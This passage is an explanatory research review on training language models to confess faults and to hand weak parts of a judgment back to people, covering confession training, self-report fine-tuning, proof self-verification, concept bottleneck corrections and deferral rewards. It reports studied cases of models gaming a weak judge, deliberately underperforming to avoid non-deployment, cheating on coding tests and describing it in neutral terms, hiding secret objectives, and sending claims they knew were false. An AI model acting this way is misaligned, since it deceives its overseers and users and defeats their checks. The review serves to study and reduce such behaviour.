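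Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without reporting it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of broken instructions that went unreported is higher. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, the model reported at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests. The summary also gives these averages for five tests of *hallucination*, in which a model states invented facts.

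| | Admitted hallucinating | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to only 95%, but they imply that the model missed about 7% of its hallucinations and falsely reported a hallucination in about 21% of its sound answers. At the same rates, the grant model would flag about 60 of the 65 wrong parts in 100 applications and 90 of the 435 right ones, so only 40% of its flags would be correct.

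Some models also admit to things they have never done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. A weak model judged both the answers and the confessions on tasks that fixed the number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, so the trained model learned to trick it by labelling sentences with the required counts. As training went on, the judge missed more violations in the answers, but the trained model confessed more accurately and eventually admitted nearly all of them. Barak and colleagues' explanation is that even a judge who counts badly can check a count once someone points out the mistake.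 Repeating the run without confession training would show how much of the improvement came from that training.

### More honest or more thorough

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed its confessions little. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the objective it had failed and less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% and deliberately answered badly. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why.

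Training may have made the model more honest, but the results would look the same if it had only made the model check its work more carefully or report faults more readily. OpenAI ran the training on ordinary tasks, where the model had no obvious reason to lie in its confession because the confession couldn't affect the answer's reward. There may therefore have been little dishonesty to correct. A better test would use situations in which the untrained model does lie in its confession. Researchers could also ask for the confession in an ordinary follow-up question to find out whether the special format matters. It may not, since *Split Personality Training* cites work at Anthropic in which honesty training in ordinary chat also improved self-reports.

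But a user who wants to know which parts of a judgment are weak may benefit more from a more thorough report than from a more candid one.

### Concealed faults and unnoticed faults

A *concealed* fault is one that the model has recognized but leaves out of its answer, while an *unnoticed* fault is one it hasn't recognized. The grant model would be concealing a fault if it wrote as though it had read two studies that it knows it never opened. If it overrates every team from a famous university without recognizing it, the fault is unnoticed.

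Confessions are much better at revealing faults a model is concealing than faults it hasn't noticed. Almost all the missed admissions OpenAI examined came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that the model was less likely to confess when it was confused than when it had broken a rule intentionally. An unreliable part of a model's reasoning is usually a fault it hasn't noticed, so the low rate of missed admissions is weak evidence of how many such parts a confession would catch. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected, and models often fail to detect errors in their own steps.

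Concealment is still common enough to be worth training against. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined agents that cheated on programming tasks and found that nearly all recognized in their reasoning that they were cheating. Their reports to the user varied widely by model. Many mentioned the cheat only in neutral terms, such as "calibration expectation", which didn't reveal that it broke the specification.

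*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared final reports from 44 model versions that had faced a conflict between their instructions and a faulty test. After correcting for errors in its automatic count, it estimates that about 83% of reports from honest episodes mentioned the conflict, compared with 51% from episodes with cheating. In honest episodes, the uncorrected share was higher for newer models, rising from 55% for versions released before July 2026 to 87% for later ones.

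For many faults, it is unclear whether the model concealed them or failed to notice them. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 records of an agent's work in which a broad query had never returned and the user then asked a question that required its results. When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data was missing, it said yes every time, though all the records in that check had missing data, so a model that always said yes would have done equally well. When he instead asked it to answer the user and add a structured report with a section for unresolved matters, it mentioned the missing results in only 29 of the 100 reports and wrote in the other 71 that nothing was unresolved.

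When Rocchia repeated the experiment, 30 reports mentioned the missing results, but in all 30 cases the answer already had. In the 70 cases where the answer left the problem out, the report did too. The model had not been trained to write such reports, so this isn't a test of confessions, but it suggests that giving a model space to report doubts is not enough. Asking a specific question about each part may work better than asking generally for anything unresolved. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in confessions, which may answer a developer's questions but miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

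A model can also dismiss a doubt as it reasons. *Trilemma* (2026) describes 20 agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and then sent it anyway. Of these, 18 first reasoned their way past the doubt, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. In a report written afterwards, a model might sincerely repeat such a claim, even though it had earlier recognized that the claim was false.

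### Admissions that nobody rewards

If a developer rewards only correct answers, whether the model admits its failures is partly a matter of chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even tiny rounding differences in the computation could change how often a model admitted failure.

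Feng and colleagues also found that checking an answer, starting a report and completing the admission can fail separately. In the puzzles, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but often didn't admit the failure. Inserting the paragraph break that had preceded reports in training made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong didn't further improve consistency. A missing admission is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't notice the fault. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts reduced the variation between runs, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

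### Learning to admit factual mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. In half, the assistant answers correctly and then confirms that its answer was true. In the other half, it answers wrongly and then admits that its answer was false. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate both the answers and the admissions.

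Li and colleagues tested the model in a setting very different from its training. They gave it a task, such as tutoring a student, and a secret objective, such as obtaining the student's email address, and told it never to reveal the objective. When they then asked whether it had hidden goals, the original model always denied it, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no secret objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. By asking further questions, they recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the secret objective from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original model.

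This transfer is impressive, but it extends only to concealed faults. The secret objective was in the model's instructions, so the model already knew it. Some of the effect may also come from weaker obedience, since revealing the secret meant disobeying an instruction. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%.

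In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested more directly what the training teaches, using hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, most of the transfer disappeared. When they trained it to say that the answer was true, much of the transfer returned. The model had therefore learned to report its own beliefs, whether or not they were right. A grant model trained this way would say that its forecasts about famous universities were reliable if it believed them.

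The method also depends on giving the model something dishonest to correct. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, not on the wrong answers, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. Before this training, GPT-4.1 judged its earlier answers correctly 99% of the time in this format. Training it only on the wrong answers reduced that to 72%. Training on admissions may therefore teach a model little if it would have made them anyway.

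Teaching a model to give wrong answers can make it less accurate. In *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong, and one trained with a new version of it got 48% wrong. When they replaced the invented wrong answers with mistakes that GPT-4.1 actually makes, the error rate fell to 11%, close to GPT-4.1's own 9% when asked again. However, the model revealed its secret objectives much less often.

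However, the method that is better at exposing secrets may not be better at finding errors, which is the task that matters most for weak sub-judgments. When Chaurasia and colleagues showed each model its own wrong answers, the model trained on real mistakes rejected 47% of them, compared with 27% for the model trained on invented mistakes. They don't report how often the models rejected their own right answers, so the model trained on real mistakes may just have become more likely to reject any answer it gave.

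### Rewarding a model for finding faults in its own proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tackled unnoticed faults more directly. They had found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model to follow each proof with a list of its faults and a grade *s*′, which is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with fatal errors. The reward is

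*R* = *R*_format × (0.76*s* + 0.24*R*_Z), where *R*_Z = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

Here *R*_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if not, *s* is the checker's grade for the proof, and *m* is a score from 0 to 1 for the model's analysis. The score *m* depends on whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The table assumes that *m* is 1 for a sound analysis and 0 for an unsound one.

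| Proof | The model's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Grade 1, no faults | 1.00 |
| Complete | Grade 0.5, invented faults | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Grade 0.5, real faults | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Grade 1, no faults | 0.38 |
| Fatal errors | Grade 0, real faults | 0.24 |
| Fatal errors | Grade 0, invented faults | 0.00 |
| Fatal errors | Grade 1, no faults | 0.00 |

For a given proof, the model gets the highest reward for assessing it honestly, and it gets more for repairing a fault than for admitting it. The check on listed faults, which Shao and colleagues call *meta-verification*, prevents a model from getting the full reward by guessing the right grade and inventing reasons for it. They used experts' ratings of earlier analyses to train a model to carry out this check. When they added the check to the separate checker's training, the average quality score of its analyses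 rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. The quality scores came from the same model that carried out the check, so some of the improvement may reflect the checker learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

AI graders can also be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that an AI grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on a hard benchmark an average of 73.8 out of 100, while human experts gave them 61.9. Counting a proof as worthless if any of 64 grading attempts judged it worthless lowered the average to 57.7.

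DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation to write, check and revise proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. There is less evidence about how well it judges its own work. When it used its own grades to choose the best of 32 attempts, the chosen proofs were clearly better than average. Shao and colleagues report that on problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults, but they don't say how many it missed.

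This comes close to rewarding a model for listing the weak parts of a judgment, but the check Shao and colleagues describe doesn't require a complete list. One fatal error is enough to justify a grade of 0, so a model could apparently get the full reward for reporting one such error and leaving out two others. A funder who fixed only the reported error would still have an unsound assessment.

### Checking that the listed faults are the right ones

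In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a checker for finding the faults that experts found. The experts mark errors throughout each proof and separate fatal ones from those that a small correction would fix. Kong and colleagues look past the earliest error because it is often trivial, and stopping there can miss the one that ruins the argument.

Their benchmark also measures how often models reject an invalid proof for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but rejected only 55% with a sound explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on this stricter measure, at 56%, among the 11 models and settings tested. These models were checking proofs written by other models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The gap matters when testing flags, because scoring only the overall verdict would credit a model with finding many faults it had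 missed.

The 2026 follow-ups make the reward more specific in other ways. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a checker to label every step of a proof, with labels taken from formal proofs that a computer can verify. Its reward uses both the share of correct steps that the checker accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects, so the checker can't score well by flagging every step. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the check on listed faults to images and finds that boxes marking the faults are a better training signal than written explanations.

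Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, saw little effect from Shao and colleagues' check, though they used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have the specially trained checking model. They had more success with a method in which one copy of a model criticizes an attempt while seeing a correct solution, and another copy learns to produce the same criticism without seeing it. After this training, Qwen3-8B reached a correct answer on hard mathematics problems 27% of the time by repeatedly criticizing and revising its attempts, up from 21% before. The experiment doesn't measure how many individual faults the model found.

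A developer could try the same method on the delivery forecast by showing one copy of the grant model what happened to past projects and training another copy to criticize the original forecasts without that information. The risk is that the first copy's criticism would rely on hindsight. If a team failed because its leader fell ill, a model trained on that criticism would learn to find weaknesses that nothing in the application supports.

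## Choosing which part to hand back and training the handover

A model that can tell which of its judgments are weak still has to decide which one is worth a person's time. The weakest part isn't always the best one to hand back, because the benefit depends on how much more accurate the user is on it. In the grant example, the weakest part is the delivery forecast, which the model gets right 60% of the time. If the user gets it right 90% of the time, handing it back raises the chance that all five parts are right from 46% to 69%. If the user also gets it right only 60% of the time, the chance stays at 46% and the user has wasted an hour.

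Suppose again that errors are independent and that every part has to be right. Let *r*ₖ be the model's reliability on part *k* and *h*ₖ the person's. Handing back that part changes the chance of a fully correct judgment by

gain = (*h*ₖ − *r*ₖ) × the product of the model's reliabilities on the other parts

The gain depends on how much better the person is than the model at a given part, so the best part to hand back can be one the model already does fairly well. For example, a user who knows the research field well but not the team might be right 65% of the time about delivery and 99% of the time about earlier research. Handing back the delivery forecast gains 3.9 percentage points, while handing back the account of earlier research gains 4.6, even though the model already gets that account right 90% of the time.

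The time a check takes can also change which part to hand back. For a user who is right about delivery 90% of the time, an hour of phone calls gains 23 points. If the same user can check the earlier research in ten minutes and gain 4.6 points, that check gains more per minute. It is the better choice when the user has only ten minutes, but the calls are better when the user has an hour.

The formula assumes that every part matters equally to the verdict, which may not be true for a particular application. If the applicants are clearly ineligible, the verdict is "reject" regardless of what the team would deliver, so the calls can't change it.

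### Correcting named concepts

The best measurements of this choice come from *concept bottleneck models*, which mostly classify images. The first stage predicts named properties, called concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second stage predicts the species from those predicted concepts alone. A person can correct a concept, and the second stage then updates its prediction.

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared six rules for choosing which concept to correct first.

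| Rule | Concept to correct first |
|---|---|
| Random | Any concept, with equal probability |
| Uncertainty | The one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 |
| Contribution | The one with the most influence on the current verdict, judged by the verdict's sensitivity to small changes |
| Expected change | The one whose correction would change the verdict most, on average |
| Expected certainty | The one whose correction would make the verdict most certain, on average |
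| Largest error | The one whose prediction is furthest from the truth |

The last rule requires knowing the truth, so it serves only as a benchmark. The expected-change rule combines uncertainty with effect. If the model gives concept *i* a probability *c*ᵢ of being present, the concept's score is

*s*ᵢ = (1 − *c*ᵢ) *D*(verdict if absent, current verdict) + *c*ᵢ *D*(verdict if present, current verdict)

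where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the grant model gives "fund" a probability of 0.6 and delivery a probability of 0.6. Learning that the team will deliver would raise "fund" to 0.95, and learning that it won't would lower it to 0.05. The forecast then scores 0.48. Another part might be a pure toss-up, at 0.5, but move "fund" only to 0.65 or 0.55. It scores 0.005, although the uncertainty rule would choose it first.

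On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts each, the uncertainty rule halved the error in naming species after 12 corrections, while random choice needed 43. Expected change worked best on images of skin disease, though its advantage over random choice was smaller, and no rule was best on every dataset. Expected change requires running the second stage about twice for every concept, but Shin and colleagues note that this normally costs far less than an expert's time.

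They also found that sharing a person's total budget of corrections across a batch of images worked better than allowing the same number for each image. A funder, for example, might do better to spend five hours on the two hardest of five applications than an hour on each. Correcting related concepts as a group was usually less effective than correcting the same number of concepts one by one, probably because related concepts give overlapping information. Even so, the uncertainty rule halved the error after correcting 7 of the 28 groups, while random choice needed 11.

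Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, added cost. Their score for each concept is

α × uncertainty + β × effect on the verdict − γ × cost

with the three weights tuned on separate examples. For chest X-rays, they consulted experts and made the hardest concepts to judge ten times as expensive as the easiest, and those in between three times as expensive. Including the costs gave better results for the same total expense. Choosing questions separately for each image also beat asking them in a fixed order. For one bird, the fixed order started with properties such as the bill shape that were visible in the photograph, while the adaptive method asked about the shape of the closed wings.

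### When corrections do not help

The bird results probably overstate how much a person could contribute, because no person made the corrections. The researchers took them from the dataset, after replacing each concept label with the majority label for the species. If most black terns have black underparts, a black tern with white underparts is labeled as having black ones. Each correction therefore contains information about the species that a person looking at the photograph might not have, and with all 112 corrections the error fell to zero.

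The error on the skin images stayed at about 29% even after every concept had been corrected. Shin and colleagues showed with artificial data how missing concepts can cause this. When the model lacked half of the concepts that determined the answer, correcting all the others still left an error of about 13%. A list of parts that omits ethics approval would limit the grant model in the same way.

A correction can make a model less accurate. Researchers often record a concept as absent when it isn't visible. When Shin and colleagues did this with bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. So if a user can't reach anyone who has worked with the team, the grant model should leave the delivery question open rather than treat the answer as "no".

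People can also be unsure. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let the simulated person give a probability instead of a definite answer. Even slight uncertainty substantially reduced the benefit of corrections for models trained only on definite answers. Training on uncertain answers recovered some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in the training data made the models worse.

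### Learning when the person is better

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to decide for itself which concepts to hand over. Each concept prediction has an extra option that passes the question to a person, and so does the final label. The objective counts 1 for every mistake, whether the model or the person makes it, and adds a charge of λ for every handover. The model should therefore hand over a part when

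model's chance of error > person's chance of error + λ

This is Chow's rule with an allowance for human mistakes. With λ = 0.1 and a user who is wrong about delivery 10% of the time, the grant model should hand back the forecast, because the forecast's 0.4 chance of error exceeds 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. It should keep the account of earlier research, because that part's 0.1 chance of error wouldn't exceed λ even if the user were never wrong.

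The results depended on the person's skill. On everyday photographs, with a simulated person who was always right about concepts and no penalty for handovers, the full model named 98.4% of the objects correctly, compared with 91.9% when it could hand over only the final label and 90.7% when it could hand over only concepts. On the bird photographs, where the simulated person's answers reflected the uncertainty that human annotators had recorded, handing over concepts had no advantage over handing over only the final label. In one example, the model handed over 5 of 112 concepts, including one about the bird's underparts, which grass partly covered. Not all the answers were correct, but they changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

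Of existing methods, this comes closest to training a model to hand back parts of a judgment, but it doesn't account for how much each part matters. Its objective weights all mistakes equally, treats concepts as independent, and applies the same penalty to a concept as to the final label. The method also needs a fixed list of concepts and examples of how a person answers each one.

### When people find the same parts hard

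A user's average accuracy can be misleading if the model hands back only hard cases. Suppose a user judges delivery correctly for 95% of established teams and 65% of new ones, and five in six teams are established. The user is right 90% of the time overall. But if the model hands back only the new teams, the user is right in 65% of the cases they receive, barely better than a model that is right 60% of the time.

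Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, call this effect "accuracy drag" and recommend choosing experts by their accuracy on questions that are hard for the model. An entrance test for such experts should therefore leave out the easy questions. In their experiment, they handed over whole questions and used the length of the model's reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Handing over the 7.5% of hard mathematics problems on which Qwen3-235B reasoned longest cut its error rate on the remaining problems from about 3% to below 1%. The method didn't help OpenAI's o3. They assumed that the person made no mistakes and counted only the problems that weren't handed over, so these figures don't include accuracy drag.

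When the helper is another model, it also matters whether both models find the same cases difficult. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap judge, JEV, that compares pairs of answers and passes a pair to GPT-6 when its confidence is low. JEV passed on 31% of 1,610 pairs, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. The paper also cites Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who found that three other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes. A second opinion from a similar model would therefore miss many of the errors that most need correcting.

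### From fixed concepts to written judgments

A written assessment lacks several features of a concept bottleneck model that make these rules work: a fixed list of parts, a probability for each, and a second stage that instantly recomputes the verdict. The grant model writes its own list, and its stated confidence is often a poor guide to which parts are wrong. Chauhan and colleagues adjusted their concept probabilities to match observed frequencies before using them. A developer would need to adjust the grant model's confidence in the same way, using past assessments in which the wrong parts had been identified.

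The effect of a part is easier to estimate because the part can be reversed, as in the earlier faithfulness test. If the grant model still recommends funding a team when it assumes the team will fail, the user doesn't need to make the calls. The advantage on bird photographs, 12 corrections against 43, probably won't be as large here. With only five parts, choosing at random would find the right one in three attempts on average, which leaves much less room for a good rule to improve on chance.

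Later steps in written reasoning also build on earlier ones, so an early correction can prevent later mistakes. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, trained a separate program to decide when an expert should take over from a model that produces its output piece by piece. In one version, the expert supplies a single word or word fragment and the model continues from there. In the other, the program chooses one point and the expert produces everything after it. In experiments on summarizing news and finding short routes through a set of cities, both versions gave better accuracy for their cost than handing over whole outputs. For the grant model, the effect of a part should therefore include its effect on later parts. For instance, a misread project length may be worth correcting before the model assesses the budget or the statistical design.

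### Asking for one input instead of passing on the case

Handing the user the whole application avoids the need to choose a part, but it can lower accuracy because the user may be worse than the model at the other four parts. A user who is right 90% of the time on delivery and 80% of the time on each of the others gets all five right 37% of the time, compared with 46% for the model. Combining the user's delivery forecast with the model's answers for the other four gives 69%.

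In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of this point with a small example. A case has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of the four combinations has its own label. The model sees only one feature, and the person sees only the other.

| | Chance of the right label |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50% |
| Person alone | 50% |
| Any rule that passes some cases to the person, based on what the model sees | 50% |
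| Model that asks the person for the missing feature | 100% |

Even a rule that always chose whichever of the two was right would reach only 75%, because both guess wrong on a quarter of the cases. Neither has enough information alone, so no way of dividing the cases between them can solve the problem.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues give a medical example of the same situation. A standard score for bleeding in the digestive tract uses nine variables, but physicians also consider others, such as whether the patient takes drugs that prevent clotting. A system that requests this information can combine it with the score.

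They also derive the best rule for choosing which cases to ask a person about when the person can answer only a limited share of them. The rule compares two predictors, one that works without the person's input and one that has learned to use it. The system should ask about the cases where the second predictor's expected loss is furthest below the first one's. A case with a high chance of error can still be a poor choice if the person's answer wouldn't reduce that chance. The rule chooses among cases, but a developer could apply the same comparison to the parts of one case.

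### Parts on which experts disagree

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might be unsure how experts would answer a question. The experts may disagree among themselves, which asking more of them won't change, or the model may not know what they think, which more expert answers can remedy. Lail measures both kinds of uncertainty for a language model that predicts how a group of experts would divide between several answers.

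The method treats the model's prediction as if it were a certain number of expert answers already collected. Suppose the grant model predicts that half of all statisticians would accept a trial's design, and past results show that its predictions are worth about five answers. If no statistician has answered yet, one who accepts the design moves the estimate from 50% to 58%. If 44 have already answered and split evenly, one more moves it only to 51%. The model's uncertainty about the next answer is the same in both cases, but further answers could remove more of it in the first. Measured as variance, the removable share is about 17% in the first case and 2% in the second, and the rest is expected disagreement. In general,

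total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + uncertainty that another answer could reduce

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, for which he knew the correct answers. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the actual spread of the rolls. The model's stated confidence was no help, since it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die and 15 when the description made its predictions almost perfect.

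He then used 3,113 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other. Buying more labels for the tenth of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the highest total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3, too small a difference from 15.0 to matter. The model was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so ranking them by estimated ignorance mostly meant ranking them by number of labels. Estimating ignorance might do better than counting labels where familiarity varies, as it probably does between budgets and forecasts, but Lail found no suitable public dataset to test this.

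A funder could start with the simple rule and ask experts about the kinds of part it has the fewest checked examples of. When experts are known to disagree about a trial design, the model should report the disagreement. Another expert's opinion wouldn't make the model's account more accurate, though the user may still need to decide whose standard to apply.

### Rewarding a safe fallback

The rules so far base the choice of what to hand over on estimates of who is likely to be right. Reinforcement learning can also train the model to make this decision directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a reward of 1 for success, *c* for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, where *c* is between 0 and 1. The fallback could be answering "I don't know", undoing a change to a database or passing the task to another model. An attempt with probability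 *p* of success has an average reward of *p*, so falling back gives a higher average reward when *p* is below *c*.

The reward is sensible, but ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to find the behaviour it favours. Early in training, the model fails at most tasks, so falling back earns more than trying. As it falls back more often, it has fewer successes to learn from. Suppose it falls back 98% of the time and succeeds and fails 1% of the time each, with *c* = 0.4. Its average reward is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.402. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, training pushes the score for success upwards with a strength of

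*p*_success × (1 − average reward) = 0.01 × 0.598 ≈ 0.006

The push shrinks towards zero as successes become rarer, so a model that always falls back can get stuck doing so, even on tasks it could learn to solve. Arora and colleagues observed this in a maze where the model could either find the exit or walk to a nearby safe square. Ordinary training quickly produced a model that always walked to the safe square when *c* was 0.3 or above, but the model stopped using it entirely when *c* was 0.1.

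Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with logarithms of the probabilities:

*J* = (1 − *c*) log *p*_success + *c* log(1 − *p*_error)

The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the push towards success in the example is now about 0.59, roughly 100 times as strong as before. In practice, the model makes several attempts at each task, and a success counts for more if it is the only one. With one success and 15 fallbacks, the success gets 25 times the weight of each fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the original reward.

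The new objective also makes the threshold less strict. Suppose training can change how often the model attempts a task but not its chance *p* of succeeding when it does. To maximise *J*, the model should then always attempt the task if *p* is at least *c*, and otherwise attempt it a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8, a model with a 60% chance of success would attempt the task half the time, whereas under the original reward it would do best by always falling back. A user could therefore see the same weak forecast flagged on one application but not on the next. If no attempt succeeds during training, however, only the incentive to avoid errors remains.

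Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with five values of *c*, each paired with an instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the least cautious setting attempted every problem, it solved about 21%, while the most cautious solved about 18% and declined about 73%, so about two thirds of the answers it gave were right.

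The trained model also beat a version of RLCR that withheld answers when its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Its tendency to decline when unsure extended to unanswerable questions in medicine, history and other subjects. The F1 score for declining, which balances missed refusals against needless ones, rose from 0.47 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.68 at *c* = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.59.

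The closest example of a partial handover is from Minesweeper. The model succeeded if it uncovered every safe square, made an error if it hit a mine, and fell back if it avoided mines but didn't finish. With a fallback reward of *c* = 0.5, it finished 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without the reward. A model that stops taking risks leaves a partly solved board that someone else could finish. But the fallback reward is the same whether one square remains or ten, so the model earns nothing extra for solving more of the board before it stops.

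### Solving or delegating

GracefulRL lets a model work on a problem before it gives up, but in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before starting whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. They had each model try every training question five times. They labelled a mathematics question "solve" if at least one attempt was right, but required at least three right attempts for a multiple-choice science question, because guessing succeeds more often there.

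They then compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of supervised training. Reinforcement learning rewarded decisions that matched the label. In supervised training, the model imitated the label alone, the label with its own reasons, or the label with a stronger model's reasons. Because the same model decides and solves, training it to decide can make it worse at solving. The researchers therefore tested every trained model on the questions again and judged its decisions by what it could still solve. The table averages their results over six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The decision score (macro F1) gives "solve" and "delegate" equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

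| Training | Decision score, mathematics | Solving ability kept | Decision score, science | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Imitating labels alone | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Imitating labels with the model's own reasons | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Imitating labels with a stronger model's reasons | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

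Models that imitated labels alone often lost most of their ability to answer questions, so labels that had been accurate before training became wrong. Reinforcement learning avoided this and produced the best decisions in mathematics, but its advantage in science was small. Yang and colleagues also tried gentler forms of supervised training on two models in mathematics. Several preserved almost all of the models' ability to solve problems but produced worse decisions than reinforcement learning.

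A model can delegate about the right number of questions but still choose the wrong ones. One model that had imitated a stronger model's reasons chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions, and it could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions to solve or delegate were right, slightly fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of the same model's decisions were right.

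The labels would be too generous for the grant model. If five independent attempts at a delivery forecast each had a 60% chance of being right, at least one would be right in 99% of cases and at least three in 68%. The forecast would usually get the label "solve", even when the user could do much better. The labels record only whether the model can succeed, but a good handover also depends on how well the user would do.

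### What a version for parts would need

Both methods hand over whole tasks. With *c* = 0.5, the reward in GracefulRL would favour handing back the whole grant verdict, including four mostly sound assessments. If each part were scored separately with the same *c*, the model would keep the forecast, which is the same problem as with the marker rewards discussed earlier.

A version for parts would need a different fallback reward for each one. Let *w*ₖ be the importance of part *k* to the verdict, *h*ₖ the person's reliability on it and λₖ the cost of asking. A developer could use these rewards:

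| What the model does with part *k* | Reward |
|---|---|
| Keeps it and is right | *w*ₖ |
| Keeps it and is wrong | 0 |
| Hands it back | *w*ₖ*h*ₖ − λₖ |

The model should hand back part *k* when *w*ₖ(*h*ₖ − *r*ₖ) is greater than λₖ. With a weight of 1, λₖ = 0.1 and a user who is right 90% of the time, the model should hand back the forecast, because the user's advantage is 0.3. It should keep the account of earlier research even if the user is right about that 99% of the time, because the advantage is only 0.09. It should also keep the forecast if the forecast hardly affects an application and has a weight of 0.2.

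To set these rewards, the developer needs labels for individual parts and records of how well people do on them. The records should come from the cases the model hands over, and the developer would have to update them as training changes which cases those are. The developer should also fix the list of parts in advance. Otherwise, a model could split the forecast into "the team will finish" and "the team will publish" and collect the fallback reward twice.

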